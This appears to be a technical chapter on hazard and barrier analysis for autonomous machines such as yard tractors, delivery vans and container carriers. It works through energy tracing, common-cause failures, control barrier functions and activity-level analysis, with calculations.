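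Only the sixth strategy is a barrier in the everyday sense. The first removes the need for a barrier, but an analyst who goes straight to the barrier column may never consider it. Some authorities address this by defining "barrier" more broadly. The U.S. Department of Energy (1997) counts design as a category of barrier, and Sklet reports the term "inherent barrier" for a change to a design parameter, such as a thicker vessel wall. With either definition, the analyst should first ask whether the energy has to be there, because every barrier costs money to maintain and can fail.

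The fifth strategy suits autonomous machines unusually well. Haddon's paper, as Runyan and Baker quote it, gives pavements and the phasing of pedestrian and vehicle traffic as examples. Software can keep a tractor to a timetable far more strictly than a supervisor can keep a driver to one. It can't enforce the timetable on workers in the same way, so the yard still needs a way to detect someone who comes back early.

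Baker and Haddon warn that the best countermeasure need not address the most important cause. Airbags, for example, protect people in crashes caused by drink, inexperience, a burst tyre or ice. Similarly, when an accident began with a missed detection, a better detector is not necessarily the best response. A lower speed limit or a fence would also help if the next accident began with something else.

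### Judging a barrier

Sklet recommends describing a barrier's performance by its effectiveness, reliability, response time, robustness in an accident, and the event that triggers it. Hollnagel's criteria add independence from other barriers and freedom from harmful side effects. For an energy trace, these criteria can be reduced to five questions.

**Can it stop this energy?** The loaded tractor carries 375,000 joules at 5 metres per second. A guard rail that could absorb 100,000 joules would stop it head-on only at speeds up to about 2.6 metres per second. The wire fence beside the lane would barely slow the tractor, but it may be adequate for keeping people out. The worksheet should therefore state whether the fence is meant to stop the tractor or people. Hollnagel also requires that changes to the main system never exceed a barrier's capacity. Raising the tractor's speed limit makes the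 guard rail less adequate, even though the rail itself hasn't changed.

**Does it act in time?** Sklet measures response time from the deviation that should trigger the barrier until the barrier has fulfilled its function. Suppose the tractor takes half a second to detect a worker and apply the brakes, then slows by 2.5 metres per second each second. From 5 metres per second, it travels 2.5 metres before braking and another 5 metres while braking. If it can see only 6 metres past the corner, it will hit a worker standing at the edge of its view at about 2.7 metres per second. The brake reduces the energy of the first blow from 935 joules to about 280 but does not prevent the blow. From 4 metres per second, the tractor needs only 5.2 metres to stop, so it would not reach the worker.

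The wording of a barrier's function affects how good the barrier looks. The response time for "apply brakes" is half a second, which looks excellent, but for "stop tractor" it is two and a half seconds, which reveals the problem at the corner.

**Is it available when needed?** The usual measure is the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the barrier fails when it is needed. Sklet reproduces the four standard safety integrity levels for safety systems that act on demand. Level 1 covers probabilities from 0.01 up to 0.1, and each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 covers 0.00001 up to 0.0001. Testing alone becomes impractical as the required probability falls. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the probability is at most 0.01 takes about 300 representative tests without a failure, and showing that it is at most 0.0001 takes about 30,000.

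Sklet distinguishes reliability from effectiveness. A gas detector that signals every time gas reaches it is reliable, but it is ineffective if it is mounted where the gas doesn't go. The distinction is harder to apply to a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a designer. If a trained detector misses one worker in a hundred, the misses may be scattered at random, or the detector may miss every crouching worker and no one else. In the second case, crouching workers have no barrier, and the average miss rate of 0.01 is wrong for every worker.

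**Is the barrier independent of the others?** The Department's 2012 handbook requires a review team to record whether barriers would fail together and how the team established this. A drawing that shows the barriers as separate boxes is weak evidence of independence, since the barriers may share a power supply.

**Can the barrier itself do harm?** The questions in *Appendix F Barrier Analysis* include whether any barrier made the outcome more severe. A hard emergency stop could throw a badly secured load off the trailer, and a locked gate could trap a worker in the lane. False alarms do harm more slowly. If the tractor stops for every blowing plastic bag, somebody will eventually turn down the sensor's sensitivity or disconnect it.

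### When two barriers fail together

*Layer-of-protection analysis* is a way to combine these judgements into a number. According to the 2022 review *Barriers Involved in the Safety Management Systems*, the oil and gas industry uses it widely, and it stresses that the layers must be independent. The analyst multiplies how often the barriers are needed by the probability that each one fails:

accidents per year = demands per year × P₁ × P₂

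Suppose somebody steps into the tractor's path ten times a year. The emergency brake fails 1 time in 100, and the horn fails to make the person jump clear 1 time in 10. If these failures are independent, both happen 1 time in 1,000, so the yard can expect 0.01 collisions a year, or one every 100 years.

Now suppose the same laser scanner triggers both. On 0.005 of demands its window is dirty, and neither the brake nor the horn responds. This is a *common cause*, one event or condition that defeats two or more barriers at once. The total failure rate of each barrier stays the same, so the dirty window accounts for half of the brake's failures and a twentieth of the horn's. On the remaining 0.995 of demands, the brake fails with probability 0.005 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.00503, and the horn with probability 0.095 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.0955. The chance that both fail is

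0.005 + 0.995 × 0.00503 × 0.0955 ≈ 0.0055

That is five and a half times the first answer, although testing each barrier separately would give the same results as before.

| Demands on which the common cause defeats both | Demands on which both fail | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | One in 100 years |
| 0.001 | 0.0019 | One in 53 years |
| 0.005 | 0.0055 | One in 18 years |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | One in 10 years |

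In the last row, the common cause accounts for every failure of the brake, so the horn adds nothing. The third row is more useful for deciding what to buy. There, a horn that fails a tenth as often, on 0.01 of demands, would lower the combined figure from 0.0055 to 0.0050. Giving the original horn its own sensor would remove the common cause and lower the combined figure to 0.001.

The weakest part of the calculation is the figure of 0.005 for common causes. A site can estimate each barrier's failure rate by testing it, but common causes are rarer and so harder to estimate this way, and the worst are ones nobody has thought of. Simply multiplying the barriers' failure rates is equivalent to setting the common-cause figure to zero, which an analyst should not do even without evidence about common causes.

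### Is detect-and-brake a barrier?

An autonomous tractor routinely detects people and brakes for them. Whether this counts as a separate barrier depends on what started the accident.

If a worker steps into the lane, the driving software should notice and stop the tractor. This is part of its ordinary job of governing wanted energy, so the analyst can record it as a control barrier between the tractor and the worker. But if the accident starts because the software fails to notice the worker, the barrier has to be something separate, such as an emergency brake with its own scanner. An analyst counts the software twice by entering its missed detections as the demand and then crediting it with braking on 99 per cent of demands.

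The European Maritime Safety Agency commissioned the classification society DNV to develop the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) for ships with autonomous or remotely controlled functions. DNV's *Specific MASS Concepts & Risk Evaluation Technique Proposed for Testing the RBAT* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of mitigation. An *internal mitigation layer* is a control function's own ability to withstand a failure or recover from it, so that normal operation continues. An *independent mitigation layer* prevents an unsafe condition from ending in a loss, and does not depend on whatever caused that condition. By these definitions, driving software that recovers from a bad camera frame has an internal layer, and a separately triggered emergency brake is an independent one.

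DNV also dropped the usual formula of probability times consequence because it expected many of the risks to come from control software, where the probability of failure is inherently hard to predict. RBAT instead combines the severity of the worst foreseeable outcome with the effectiveness of the mitigations. To find that outcome, the analyst assumes that a hazard is present and that nothing mitigates the failure. For example, a loss of steering close to shore is assumed to end in a grounding.

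This rating avoids invented numbers and directs attention to independence, which the common-cause calculation also shows to be decisive. Its drawback is that two ships with equally severe outcomes and equally effective mitigations would get the same rating even if one lost its steering far more often. Where a site has sound failure data, as it may for brakes and relays, it should use them alongside the rating.

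### Functions that share a camera or a model

Designers often give one machine several protective functions. The tractor might slow down near people, stop for obstacles and alert a remote supervisor. To count the barriers, the analyst can list the sensor, decision and action for each function and look for elements that appear more than once. The pairs below are constructed examples.

| Functions | Shared element | What could defeat both |
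|---|---|---|
| Slowing near people; emergency stop | Camera | Mud on the lens |
| Two cameras, each feeding a copy of one trained model | Model | A posture the model never learned to recognise |
| Camera with a trained model; laser scanner | Brakes | A brake fault |
| Onboard detector; remote supervisor | Video feed | Mud on the lens |

Two functions that share a camera count as one barrier against camera failure, because both fail when the camera does. If the camera gives no usable image on 0.005 of demands, the pair must fail on at least 0.005 of demands, however good the software is. The same limit applies to a shared model. A second camera helps when the first is dirty or badly placed, but if both cameras feed copies of the same model, both copies may miss a crouching worker.

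Using two different models would be better, but their failures may still not be independent. If both developers trained on pictures of people walking upright, both models may have trouble detecting crouching people. The analyst needs evidence of how often both models fail on the *same* scenes, which separate accuracy figures cannot show. Pairing a camera with a scanner that measures distance without having to recognise objects makes a more convincing case for independence, although thick fog may blind both.

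A remote supervisor who sees the yard only through the tractor's own camera cannot see what the camera misses, so the supervisor is not a fully separate barrier. This is the item analysts are most likely to count separately by mistake, because a person seems so different from a computer.

### The "occurrence barrier" of a nuclear robot

Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, show how a designer might avoid relying on a trained model at all. They outline a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is adequately safe, for a hypothetical robot boat that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel. They analyze the hazard of a collision with the pond's structure or contents, which they assume would give a radiation dose below 2 millisieverts.

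They address the collision with an "occurrence barrier", which makes the unwanted event less likely. They argue that most of a robot designer's work is on barriers of this kind, because the barriers that protect people afterwards are usually outside the robot. They propose two versions.

The first is a ring of whiskers around the boat. When a whisker touches something, it presses a small switch, which opens a relay and cuts the power to the propellers. A more complex system might steer the boat away or reverse it, which this guard cannot do, but engineers can work out how the guard will behave and how often it will fail. It also shares no sensors or decision-making with the navigation software. Because the boat keeps moving after the power is cut, designers of a real system would have to show that the whiskers reach further than the boat coasts.

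In the second version, the boat takes evasive action. Either a trained image classifier or a separate collision sensor, such as ultrasound or lidar, can trigger the manoeuvre when it detects an obstacle. Explicit rules, which engineers can check mathematically, then determine what the boat does. If the manoeuvre takes too long, a timer can trigger the complete stop used in the first version.

Anderson and Dennis considered it infeasible to place any safety claim on the classifier. In the layer-of-protection calculation, this means giving it a failure probability of 1, so the safety argument depends on the other sensor. The classifier may still prevent collisions in practice. It can trigger avoidance but cannot block it, so the other sensor can still act when the classifier misses something. However, a false alarm from the classifier could cause a collision by triggering an unnecessary swerve.

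They were reasonably certain that the whisker guard could be used straight away, whereas the second version needed verification tools that were not yet mature. Even with the simple guard, the intelligent software has to navigate well enough that the guard doesn't act often. If the boat keeps bumping into things, the switches wear out and the operator may be tempted to disable them. This standard is much easier to meet than navigating well enough to do without the guard.

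The robot was imaginary, and the published case has placeholders where a real case would have documents. It shows how such an argument could be made, but contains no evidence that a whisker guard has prevented a boat from colliding with anything.

### Control barrier functions

In control engineering, a *control barrier function* is a mathematical expression that a controller uses to keep a machine within a set of safe states. The term can be confused with ETBA's "control barrier" and with Sklet's "barrier function", which means a barrier's purpose.

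Let x be the state of the machine, such as its position and speed. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The controller may then choose only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

where α is a positive constant. The condition lets h shrink, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. If h starts at h₀, it can never fall below h₀e^(−αt) after time t, so a machine that starts in a safe state stays in one. In practice the controller usually takes the action that the ordinary driving software wants and alters it as little as the condition allows.

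Suppose the tractor must stay at least 2 metres from a person standing still in front of it. If d is the distance between them in metres, then h = d − 2. Driving forward at speed v reduces d, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ α(d − 2). If α is 0.5 per second, the tractor may approach at up to 5 metres per second when the person is 12 metres away, up to 2 metres per second at 6 metres, and not at all at 2 metres.

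The guarantee is a theorem about a model in which the tractor can change speed instantly. At the blind corner, the tractor first detects the worker at 6 metres while travelling at 5 metres per second. The rule requires it to slow to 2 metres per second immediately, which no brake can do. A better function also subtracts the braking distance: h = d − 2 − v²/5, for brakes that slow the tractor by 2.5 metres per second every second. At the corner this gives 6 − 2 − 5 = −1, so the tractor is already in an unsafe state when it first detects the worker, and the guarantee does not apply. To keep h at zero or above, the tractor has to come round the corner at no more than about 4.5 metres per second, or 3.4 once the half-second delay is included. At the design stage, an analyst can use this calculation to set a speed limit and enter it on the worksheet.

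The method also assumes that the controller has an accurate estimate of the state. If the sensor overstates the distance by 3 metres, the simpler rule will allow the tractor to hit the person at half a metre per second. If the person walks towards the tractor, the calculation has to include their speed too. If the detector misses the person altogether, the controller has no value for d, and its condition will remain satisfied until the collision.

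In ETBA's terms, a control barrier function in the driving software is normally part of a control barrier, because it governs wanted energy. It could be part of a safety barrier if it ran on a separate computer with its own sensor and could override the driving software. The proof would be the same either way, so the analyst has to check the wiring and sensors to tell which kind of barrier the tractor has.

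## The activity as the unit of analysis

Checking the tractor's wiring and sensors can show whether its emergency brake is independent, but not whether the tractor has an order to leave a dock while somebody is still inside the trailer.

Suppose the tractor has coupled to a trailer at the dock, and a forklift is inside the trailer, loading the last pallets. The dispatch software orders the tractor to leave. The trailer rolls away, and the forklift backs out into the gap and drops to the ground. The forklift and its driver together weigh 4 tonnes, so their 1.2-metre fall from the dock releases about 47,000 joules. This happens even though the lane ahead of the tractor is clear, its brakes work and its order is valid.

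*Activity-level analysis* is hazard analysis whose unit is the whole activity. An activity is a piece of work with a purpose, a place, participants and phases, and it includes set-up, interruptions, recovery and maintenance. The table compares the activity with three narrower units, using the accident at the dock as an example.

| Unit | What the analyst studies | What the analyst would find |
|---|---|---|
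| Component: a brake valve | How the valve can stick, leak or wear out | Nothing, because the valve works |
| Function: pulling a trailer away | What happens if the tractor does this too early, too late or not at all | That "too early" is possible, but not what would be inside the trailer |
| Machine: the tractor | The energies on board and what the tractor could hit | Collisions, but not the forklift's fall, because the forklift isn't part of the tractor |
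| Activity: loading and moving trailers | Everyone and everything involved, in each phase | That the forklift falls if the tractor leaves before it is out |

The function row comes close, and an experienced analyst might get from there to the forklift, but the method doesn't help with that last step. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, had this problem when they analysed a robot waiter design function by function. They could establish that the robot might cross a room too fast, but they couldn't judge how serious that was without knowing whether it would hit a chair or a child.

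The narrower analyses are still necessary, because an activity-level analysis won't explain why a valve sticks. It does help decide how reliable the valve has to be, since that depends on who is standing in front of the tractor.

### What else is in the yard

The energy from the forklift's height above the ground belongs to another machine. Loads also add energy. In *Collision hazard Modeling and Analysis in a multi-mobile robots system transportation task*, Bensaci, Zennir and colleagues (2023) studied two robots that carry toxic, flammable and explosive chemicals around a laboratory. They list a collision between loaded robots and one between empty robots as different accidents. The robots are the same in both, so an analyst who studied only the robots would have no reason to separate the two accidents.

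Sharing data creates another kind of dependence between machines. If a crane reports the wrong position for a container it has just put down, the error may not harm the crane, whose job is finished, but a tractor that plans its route from that report may drive into the container.

People are harder to list than machines because they change roles. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly (2009), in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, describe people who stand by to intervene, who maintain the machine, who work beside it and who go out to rescue it. They note that analysts often ignore the rescuer, and cite a British Army officer who died in Afghanistan while trying to retrieve a downed unmanned aircraft. The same person may take on several of these roles in a day, and people under pressure will step outside the role the procedure gives them.

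In the freight yard, rescue begins when a tractor stops with a fault halfway along the lane. Somebody then has to walk out to it, in a lane that was protected only by keeping people out, while other tractors may still be running. An analysis of the tractor alone might reasonably leave this out, because stopping is the safe outcome for the tractor. If the lane slopes by 2 per cent and the fitter releases the brakes to tow the tractor and its trailer away, the 30-tonne combination can roll even with the motor off. After 10 metres it has dropped 0.2 metres and, ignoring friction, is moving at about 2 metres per second with 59,000 joules of kinetic energy.

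Maintenance has a similar effect, because it takes people inside the barriers and often requires them to remove some. Maintenance errors can also cause accidents later. Alexander and colleagues mention two that led to crashes of unmanned aircraft.

People who work beside the machine need to be able to predict it. Alexander and colleagues give the example of a car on an empty road, which could safely drive on either side; the rule to keep left exists for other traffic. They conclude that an autonomous system can be too clever and flexible to be safe. A tractor that worked out a new route for every trip might save a few minutes a day, but forklift drivers would never learn where to look for it, which would remove a barrier against collisions in the yard.

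Operators of nuclear and chemical plants have long struggled to stay alert through quiet periods and then act suddenly with little recent practice. Alexander and colleagues expect supervisors of unmanned aircraft to have the same trouble. They recommend starting the analysis without any feature that exists purely for safety, including an operator whose only job is to intervene, and adding such features once the need for them is clear. This fits the order of steps in ETBA and makes it harder to dismiss each hazard by assuming that the operator will prevent it.

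They also warn against counting one benefit several times. Taking the driver out of the cab removes the risk to the driver. A designer might use that reduction in risk to justify cheaper brakes, and a site manager might use it again to justify fewer supervisors. Separate analyses of the tractor and the staffing plan could each look acceptable. An analysis of the whole activity has the same people review both decisions.

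### The York method

The direct precedent for using ETBA on autonomous systems is *Deriving Safety Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, from the University of York. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly presented it in July 2009 at a technical conference of a British defence research programme, according to Rob Alexander's publication list. As Bensaci and colleagues describe the method, it first uses ETBA and checklists to produce a basic list of hazards, then functional failure analysis and HAZOP to add detail.

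In functional failure analysis, analysts consider what happens if the system doesn't perform a function, performs it when it shouldn't, or performs it wrongly, and they repeat this for each of the system's functions. HAZOP (hazard and operability study) comes from the chemical industry. A team applies guide words such as "more", "less", "reverse" and "late" to each flow into or out of the system, whether liquid, force or signal.

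This order makes sense because a team can trace energies before anyone has written the software. At the dock, the trace would include a row for the forklift's height, with the trailer floor listed as its support. The team could then examine how the function "pull the trailer away" might go wrong, already knowing that "too early" means a 1.2-metre fall. With checklists, the team can find hazards that tracing tends to miss, such as the nitrogen in the charging room.

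There is no established count of later uses. Bensaci and colleagues name nine robot safety studies that rely on older techniques, and they mention ETBA only for the York study. No later title on Alexander's publication list refers to energy tracing, though a paper may use a method that its title doesn't name. Neither list was meant to track uses of the method, so they are only weak evidence that it rarely appears elsewhere in the literature on robots.

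Later guidance from the University of York names HAZOP and STPA as the techniques most commonly used to analyse autonomous driving. It describes checklists and brainstorming as poorly suited to this purpose because road driving involves so many situations. This is some evidence against relying on the first stage of the 2009 method on a public road. The evidence is weaker for a fenced yard, where there are fewer situations and the people who work there can describe most of them.

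### Describing the work before tracing it

An analyst who starts from a description of the tractor will trace only the tractor's energies. Tracing the energies in an activity requires a description of the activity, which most sites don't have. They have a manual for each machine, a site plan and a set of procedures that different people wrote at different times.

At the Finnish research centre VTT, Tiusanen (2014) developed a three-level approach to automated work machines, described in *An approach for the assessment of safety risks*. It combines practices from system safety, machinery safety and industrial safety, and Tiusanen tried it in four case studies, three on ore transport in mines and one on container handling. In the first case, an ore-transport system already in use, the analysis became more detailed at each step. The team began with a preliminary hazard analysis, then did a HAZOP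 study of the system's operations and functions, and then another of the control system on board the machines.

The third and fourth cases added an operating hazard analysis of people's tasks, which is the most likely of the three analyses to identify the fitter in the lane. Tiusanen concluded that the approach and its methods were applicable to such systems, and the companies involved adopted them. This is better evidence than exists for most methods in this field, though it comes from the person who developed the approach. None of the four cases used ETBA, though it would fit alongside the preliminary hazard analysis.

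An *activity diagram* is useful for showing how people and machines interact. It is a flow chart with a separate lane for each participant, so every arrow from one lane to another is a handover. The table below presents the same kind of information for the dock, with invented times.

| Time | Forklift driver | Dispatch software | Tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Scans the last pallet inside the trailer | Marks the trailer as ready | Waits, already coupled |
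| 1 second | Starts to back out | Orders the tractor to leave | Receives the order |
| 15 seconds | Still inside | Shows the job as under way | Pulls away |
| 20 seconds | Would have reached the dock | Shows the job as under way | Has been moving for 5 seconds |

The problem is in the first row, where the scan shows that the last pallet is in the trailer, but the software treats it as showing that the forklift is out. Testing either machine on its own would not reveal this. If the tractor gains 0.3 metres per second each second, the trailer is 3.75 metres from the dock by the time the forklift would have reached the dock. With a lock that holds the trailer until the driver releases it from the dock, the handover would mean that the forklift is out.

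Diagrams like this usually show the work going well. The analyst has to go through each handover again and consider what happens if it comes early, late, from the wrong person, or not at all. The diagram also needs branches for days when the tractor breaks down, a shift ends halfway through a job, or a visiting driver turns up at the wrong dock. The people who do the work can often supply these branches from memory.

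Dividing the work into activities also changes what a risk figure means. In a process plant, the risk on a given day depends heavily on whether somebody is welding or opening a pipe, and an annual average hides this. The same is true of the yard. Suppose the tractors run for 6,000 hours a year, and for 60 of those hours a fitter is working in the lane. Suppose too that the expected rate of collisions with people is one per million hours in normal running and one per 10,000 hours while the fitter is there. The expected number of collisions in a year is

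5,940 × 0.000001 + 60 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0059 + 0.0060 ≈ 0.012

One per cent of the hours contribute half the risk, at a rate about 50 times the annual average. A manager who compares that average with a target may therefore approve a repair job that nobody would accept if they assessed it separately. Stopping the tractors for those 60 hours a year would remove half the risk and reduce running time by 1 per cent.

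### Speed and access in a delivery depot

The conditions of an activity can matter as much as the machine. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) analyses a depot where delivery vans drive themselves between drop-off, washing, charging, loading and collection. Lidar and cameras around the depot track every vehicle and pedestrian, and a central computer sends each van its path ten times a second. The vans keep their own obstacle detection and emergency braking.

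The team followed ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. They applied four guide words to each required function: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. This gave eight hazardous events, from which they derived six safety goals. They gave each goal a class based on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well somebody could control it. The lowest class, QM, requires only ordinary quality management. The classes above it run from A to D, with D the most demanding.

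| What the safety goal concerns | Slow, access restricted | Fast, access restricted | Fast, access unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection on the van | QM | QM | B |
| Braking | QM | QM | B |
| Limits on speed and acceleration | A | A | C |
| Communication with the depot | QM | QM | A |
| Depot sensors | QM | A | C |
| Emergency stop | QM | A | C |

Pandey and colleagues recommend starting with slow vans (below 10 miles per hour) in a restricted area and leaving fast vans (10 to 25 miles per hour) among unrestricted pedestrians until last. In their ratings, controlling who can walk into the area has a larger effect than controlling speed. Raising the speed while access stays restricted raises two of the six goals by one class each. Opening the area to pedestrians at the higher speed raises all six, five of them by two classes.

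The fourth combination, slow vans among people who can walk anywhere, has no column. This gap is important because many depots would find it easier to slow their vans than to keep staff out of the yard.

The depot's speed limit is 15 miles per hour, but the rating for severe injury is based on an impact at 25, which carries almost three times the energy. The higher speed may be right for unintended acceleration, one of the eight hazards, because that could take a van past the limit. It is harder to justify for the other seven. The design also stops a van that loses contact with the depot for more than 3 seconds, based on a miscalculation that a van at 15 miles per hour covers 10 metres in that time, which is the range of its own sensors. It covers about 20 metres, so the time limit would have to be 1.5 seconds, and even that leaves no distance for braking. The van's own obstacle detection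 should still work in the meantime, but the timer offers less protection than its designers intended.

All eight hazardous events are collisions with a pedestrian, which is the most telling result for activity-level analysis. The depot also washes, charges and loads vans, but the list includes no shock from a charger, hand caught in a washing machine's brushes or falling parcel. The method misses these hazards because it starts from failures of the driving system's functions. It is a sound way to set requirements for those functions, but an energy trace would start from what could hurt people at the depot and would identify the charger early.

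### Encounters with no natural end

Restricting access to the depot lowers the risk and shortens the analysis, because fewer things can happen where few people can go. Without a fence, it is hard to tell when the list of things an autonomous machine might encounter is complete.

Alexander and colleagues had to decide where to draw the system boundary while working on their method for safety requirements. In practice, they use expected scenarios as the unit of analysis and define the system as the autonomous machine, its controls and one responsible operator. The scenario then determines what the system has to respond to. They call this basically adequate, though they admit that naming a single operator encourages people to look for a single person to blame. They prefer a model of the whole system that includes both people and machines, but engineers had few tools for building one.

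A scenario sets a boundary by leaving things out, and what it leaves out may cause the accident. "Tractor hauls trailer to dock 4" is a good scenario for the yard, but it includes no strap, open gate or worker. *Safety analysis of autonomous excavator functionality* describes an early attempt at hazard analysis for a digging robot, where working directly in an unstructured environment also exposed problems with the existing methods.

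Over six sessions between April and June 2011, Dogramadzi and colleagues applied guide words such as "omission", "early" and "late" to the robot waiter's tasks. The guide words worked well for internal errors, but the discussion kept drifting to what else might be in the café, and they gave no help with that. The only outside features that came up were those already in the robot's task description.

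Dogramadzi and colleagues separated a robot café waiter's mission, which was to take orders and deliver drinks, from everything else it had to cope with to stay in the café without hurting anybody. A *non-mission interaction* is an encounter with something in the surroundings that has no part in the system's assigned task, such as a child who isn't buying a drink, a guide dog or a hole in the floor. They came to think that handling such encounters may account for most of what an autonomous robot has to be able to do.

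They also use the idea to distinguish automatic machines from autonomous ones. A driverless railway is automatic in their sense, because its builders keep almost everything except trains off the track, or leave people to deal with whatever gets on. An autonomous machine has to manage the encounters itself. By this measure, the yard tractor is close to automatic while the gate is shut, but when the fitter props the gate open, the tractor needs abilities it may not have.

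### Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis

This work produced a method called Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA). The team starts with the robot's environment and looks for features the robot might meet, whether or not they relate to its task. The guide words fall into three groups. The examples come from a trial on a robot that guides elderly people around a care home.

| Group | Guide words | Examples from the care home |
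|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Areas, surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, other | Corridor, polished tiles, full-height mirror, water from sprinklers |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Point, linear, surface, volumetric | Noisy washing machine, doorstep, spilt beads, wheelchair |
| Agents | Automatic systems, autonomous systems, animals, humans | Cleaning robot, guide dog, child playing with the robot |

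An agent is anything that moves with a purpose. The method further divides volumetric obstacles into those that can't move, those that can be pushed, and those that move without a purpose. The geometry reflects how a robot might perceive an object through its sensors before identifying it.

For each feature, the team records how the robot should interact with it, how that interaction could fail, what the consequences would be and what could prevent the failure. The care-home worksheet for a staircase includes the robot failing to notice the stairs, falling and hitting the person it was guiding. The suggested measures include a sensor that points at the floor, a baby gate, and a care home without stairs.

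ESHA and ETBA catch different problems. ESHA lists a full-height mirror, which has no energy worth tracing but may confuse a laser scanner and so defeat a barrier. One group of beginners in a tutorial considered a search-and-rescue robot that might drive over a ledge in a burning building, and proposed anchoring it with an explosive bolt. Their inexperience limits what the example shows, but ESHA's worksheet has no column that would prompt anyone to object to the bolt, whereas an energy trace of the recommendation would begin with the explosive.

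The trials were small. At a workshop in September 2011, four people spent less than two hours on the robot waiter and needed help from the method's developers to finish. They ignored one column of the worksheet because they found it hard to fill in. The group working on the rescue robot said the method made them consider things they might otherwise have missed, but nobody involved knew enough about rescue work to be confident in the results. The most extensive trial was a care-home study by a master's student in 2012. Dogramadzi and colleagues say openly that its list of features came from brainstorming and not from a visit to a care home, which is an odd way to conduct an environmental survey.

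None of the trials was a complete analysis, and none compared ESHA with another method under equal conditions. They show that the guide words prompt people to think about the surroundings, but not how many hazards the guide words miss.

The 2014 paper nevertheless claimed that the classification was complete at its most general level, because everything a robot perceives is either part of the background or an object, and every object looks like a point, a line, a surface or a volume. Harper, who had helped develop the original method, and Caleb-Solly withdrew much of this claim in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2021). They call the guide words an informal model that "lacks any objective proof of completeness". They looked for a firmer basis in formal ontology, the study of what kinds of thing there are, but found no existing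 framework with all the properties they wanted. By then they had tried ESHA at further workshops, where the response was generally positive, but most of the participants were robotics researchers and students with no professional experience of safety analysis.

Harper and Caleb-Solly want a proof partly for legal reasons. British law requires a developer to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. After an accident, a developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that it lay outside the developer's responsibility, but both defences are difficult to make for a machine sent into an unbounded environment. Harper and Caleb-Solly hope to show that an analyst has considered every category of feature, though they accept that nobody can list every instance.

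Even with a proof of that kind, much of the analysis would remain. "Humans" is a complete category that includes the worker who walked into the tractor's lane, but it doesn't indicate that the worker would come through the gate. The strap would also be on the list, as a small object that something can move. The accident came from the two together, because the strap was the worker's reason for going into the lane. A list of 40 features contains 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, so no team can work through the combinations one by one.

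ETBA offers a practical way to decide what to keep, although this use is an untested proposal. A feature of the surroundings goes on the worksheet if it carries energy that could hurt someone, is itself a target, or could weaken a barrier. A puddle qualifies because it lengthens the tractor's braking distance, and the strap qualifies because it gives people a reason to go through the gate. A poster on the dock wall doesn't qualify unless it shows a life-size photograph of a worker and the tractor keeps stopping for it.

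## A worked analysis of an autonomous container yard

Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues explain in *Safety and Dependability of Autonomous Systems in Container Terminals* that large seaports could control the safety of automation fairly easily by isolating the machines from everybody else. Smaller terminals can seldom close off the whole area, so their machines would have to work among people and ordinary vehicles. Small ports also have visitors, puddles and blind corners.

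In the AUTOPORT project, VTT studied a port with an autonomous container yard. *Safety engineering approaches and system analysis methods for autonomous mobile machinery* (Tiusanen, Malm and colleagues, 2021) outlines the test case, in which about half a dozen automated machines carry containers along set routes also used by manual trucks, work machines and pedestrians. According to *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023), a terminal operating system controls the yard's logistics, an equipment control system gives each machine the next part of its route, and an access control system governs entry to the area.

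VTT analysed this system with HAZOP and STPA. The energy trace below is a new exercise that uses the same setting, and VTT was not involved in it. The safety scanner's range comes from VTT's publications. All other figures for the yard are assumptions.

### The yard and its energies

The yard has six shuttle carriers, each a tall frame on wheels that straddles a container, lifts it and drives away with it.

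| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Mass of a carrier, empty and loaded | 40 and 70 tonnes |
| Top speed | 6 m/s |
| Delay between detecting a person and braking | 0.5 s |
| Braking | 1.5 m/s² |
| Greatest height of a lifted container | 10 m |
| Range of the safety scanner | 4 m |
| Mass and speed of a loaded truck | 40 tonnes, 8 m/s |

Laser scanners at the front and rear of each carrier trigger an emergency brake. Staff wear radio tags, and the equipment control system slows any carrier that comes near one. Under a call-in rule, anyone on foot must radio the control room before entering a stacking lane or approaching a stopped carrier. The controller then closes that lane or stretch of route to the carriers.

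At top speed a loaded carrier has a kinetic energy of ½ × 70,000 × 6², or 1.26 megajoules (MJ). At 3 metres per second it has a quarter of that, 0.315 MJ. A 30-tonne container held 10 metres up stores 30,000 × 9.8 × 10, or about 2.9 MJ, more than twice the loaded carrier's energy at top speed. A loaded truck at 8 metres per second has 1.28 MJ, slightly more than the carrier.

### How fast a carrier may drive

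The carrier runs on wheels at its corners and can roll over anyone it knocks down, so there is no safe speed for contact. It has to stop first. The distance it needs is

D = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking. From 6 metres per second the carrier covers 3 metres during the delay and 12 while braking, 15 in all. From 3 metres per second it needs 1.5 + 3, or 4.5 metres.

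A speed limit then follows from the distance at which the carrier reliably detects a person. Heikkilä and colleagues put the safe range of outdoor sensors at about 4 metres and expected it to reach 7 within a few years. The first two outdoor safety sensors had just come onto the European market in 2019. One was a laser scanner, which was accurate but sensitive to dust, moisture and rain. The other was a radar, which coped better with weather but was less exact about direction. In *Safety risk sources of autonomous mobile machines*, Malm, Tiusanen and colleagues give the same 4 metres for sensors certified to performance level d, the second highest of five reliability grades for safety functions. They date the figure to 2019, so anyone repeating the exercise should use the certified range of the sensor on the machine.

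Setting D to 4 metres and solving for v gives

v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − at = √(0.5625 + 12) − 0.75 ≈ 2.8 m/s

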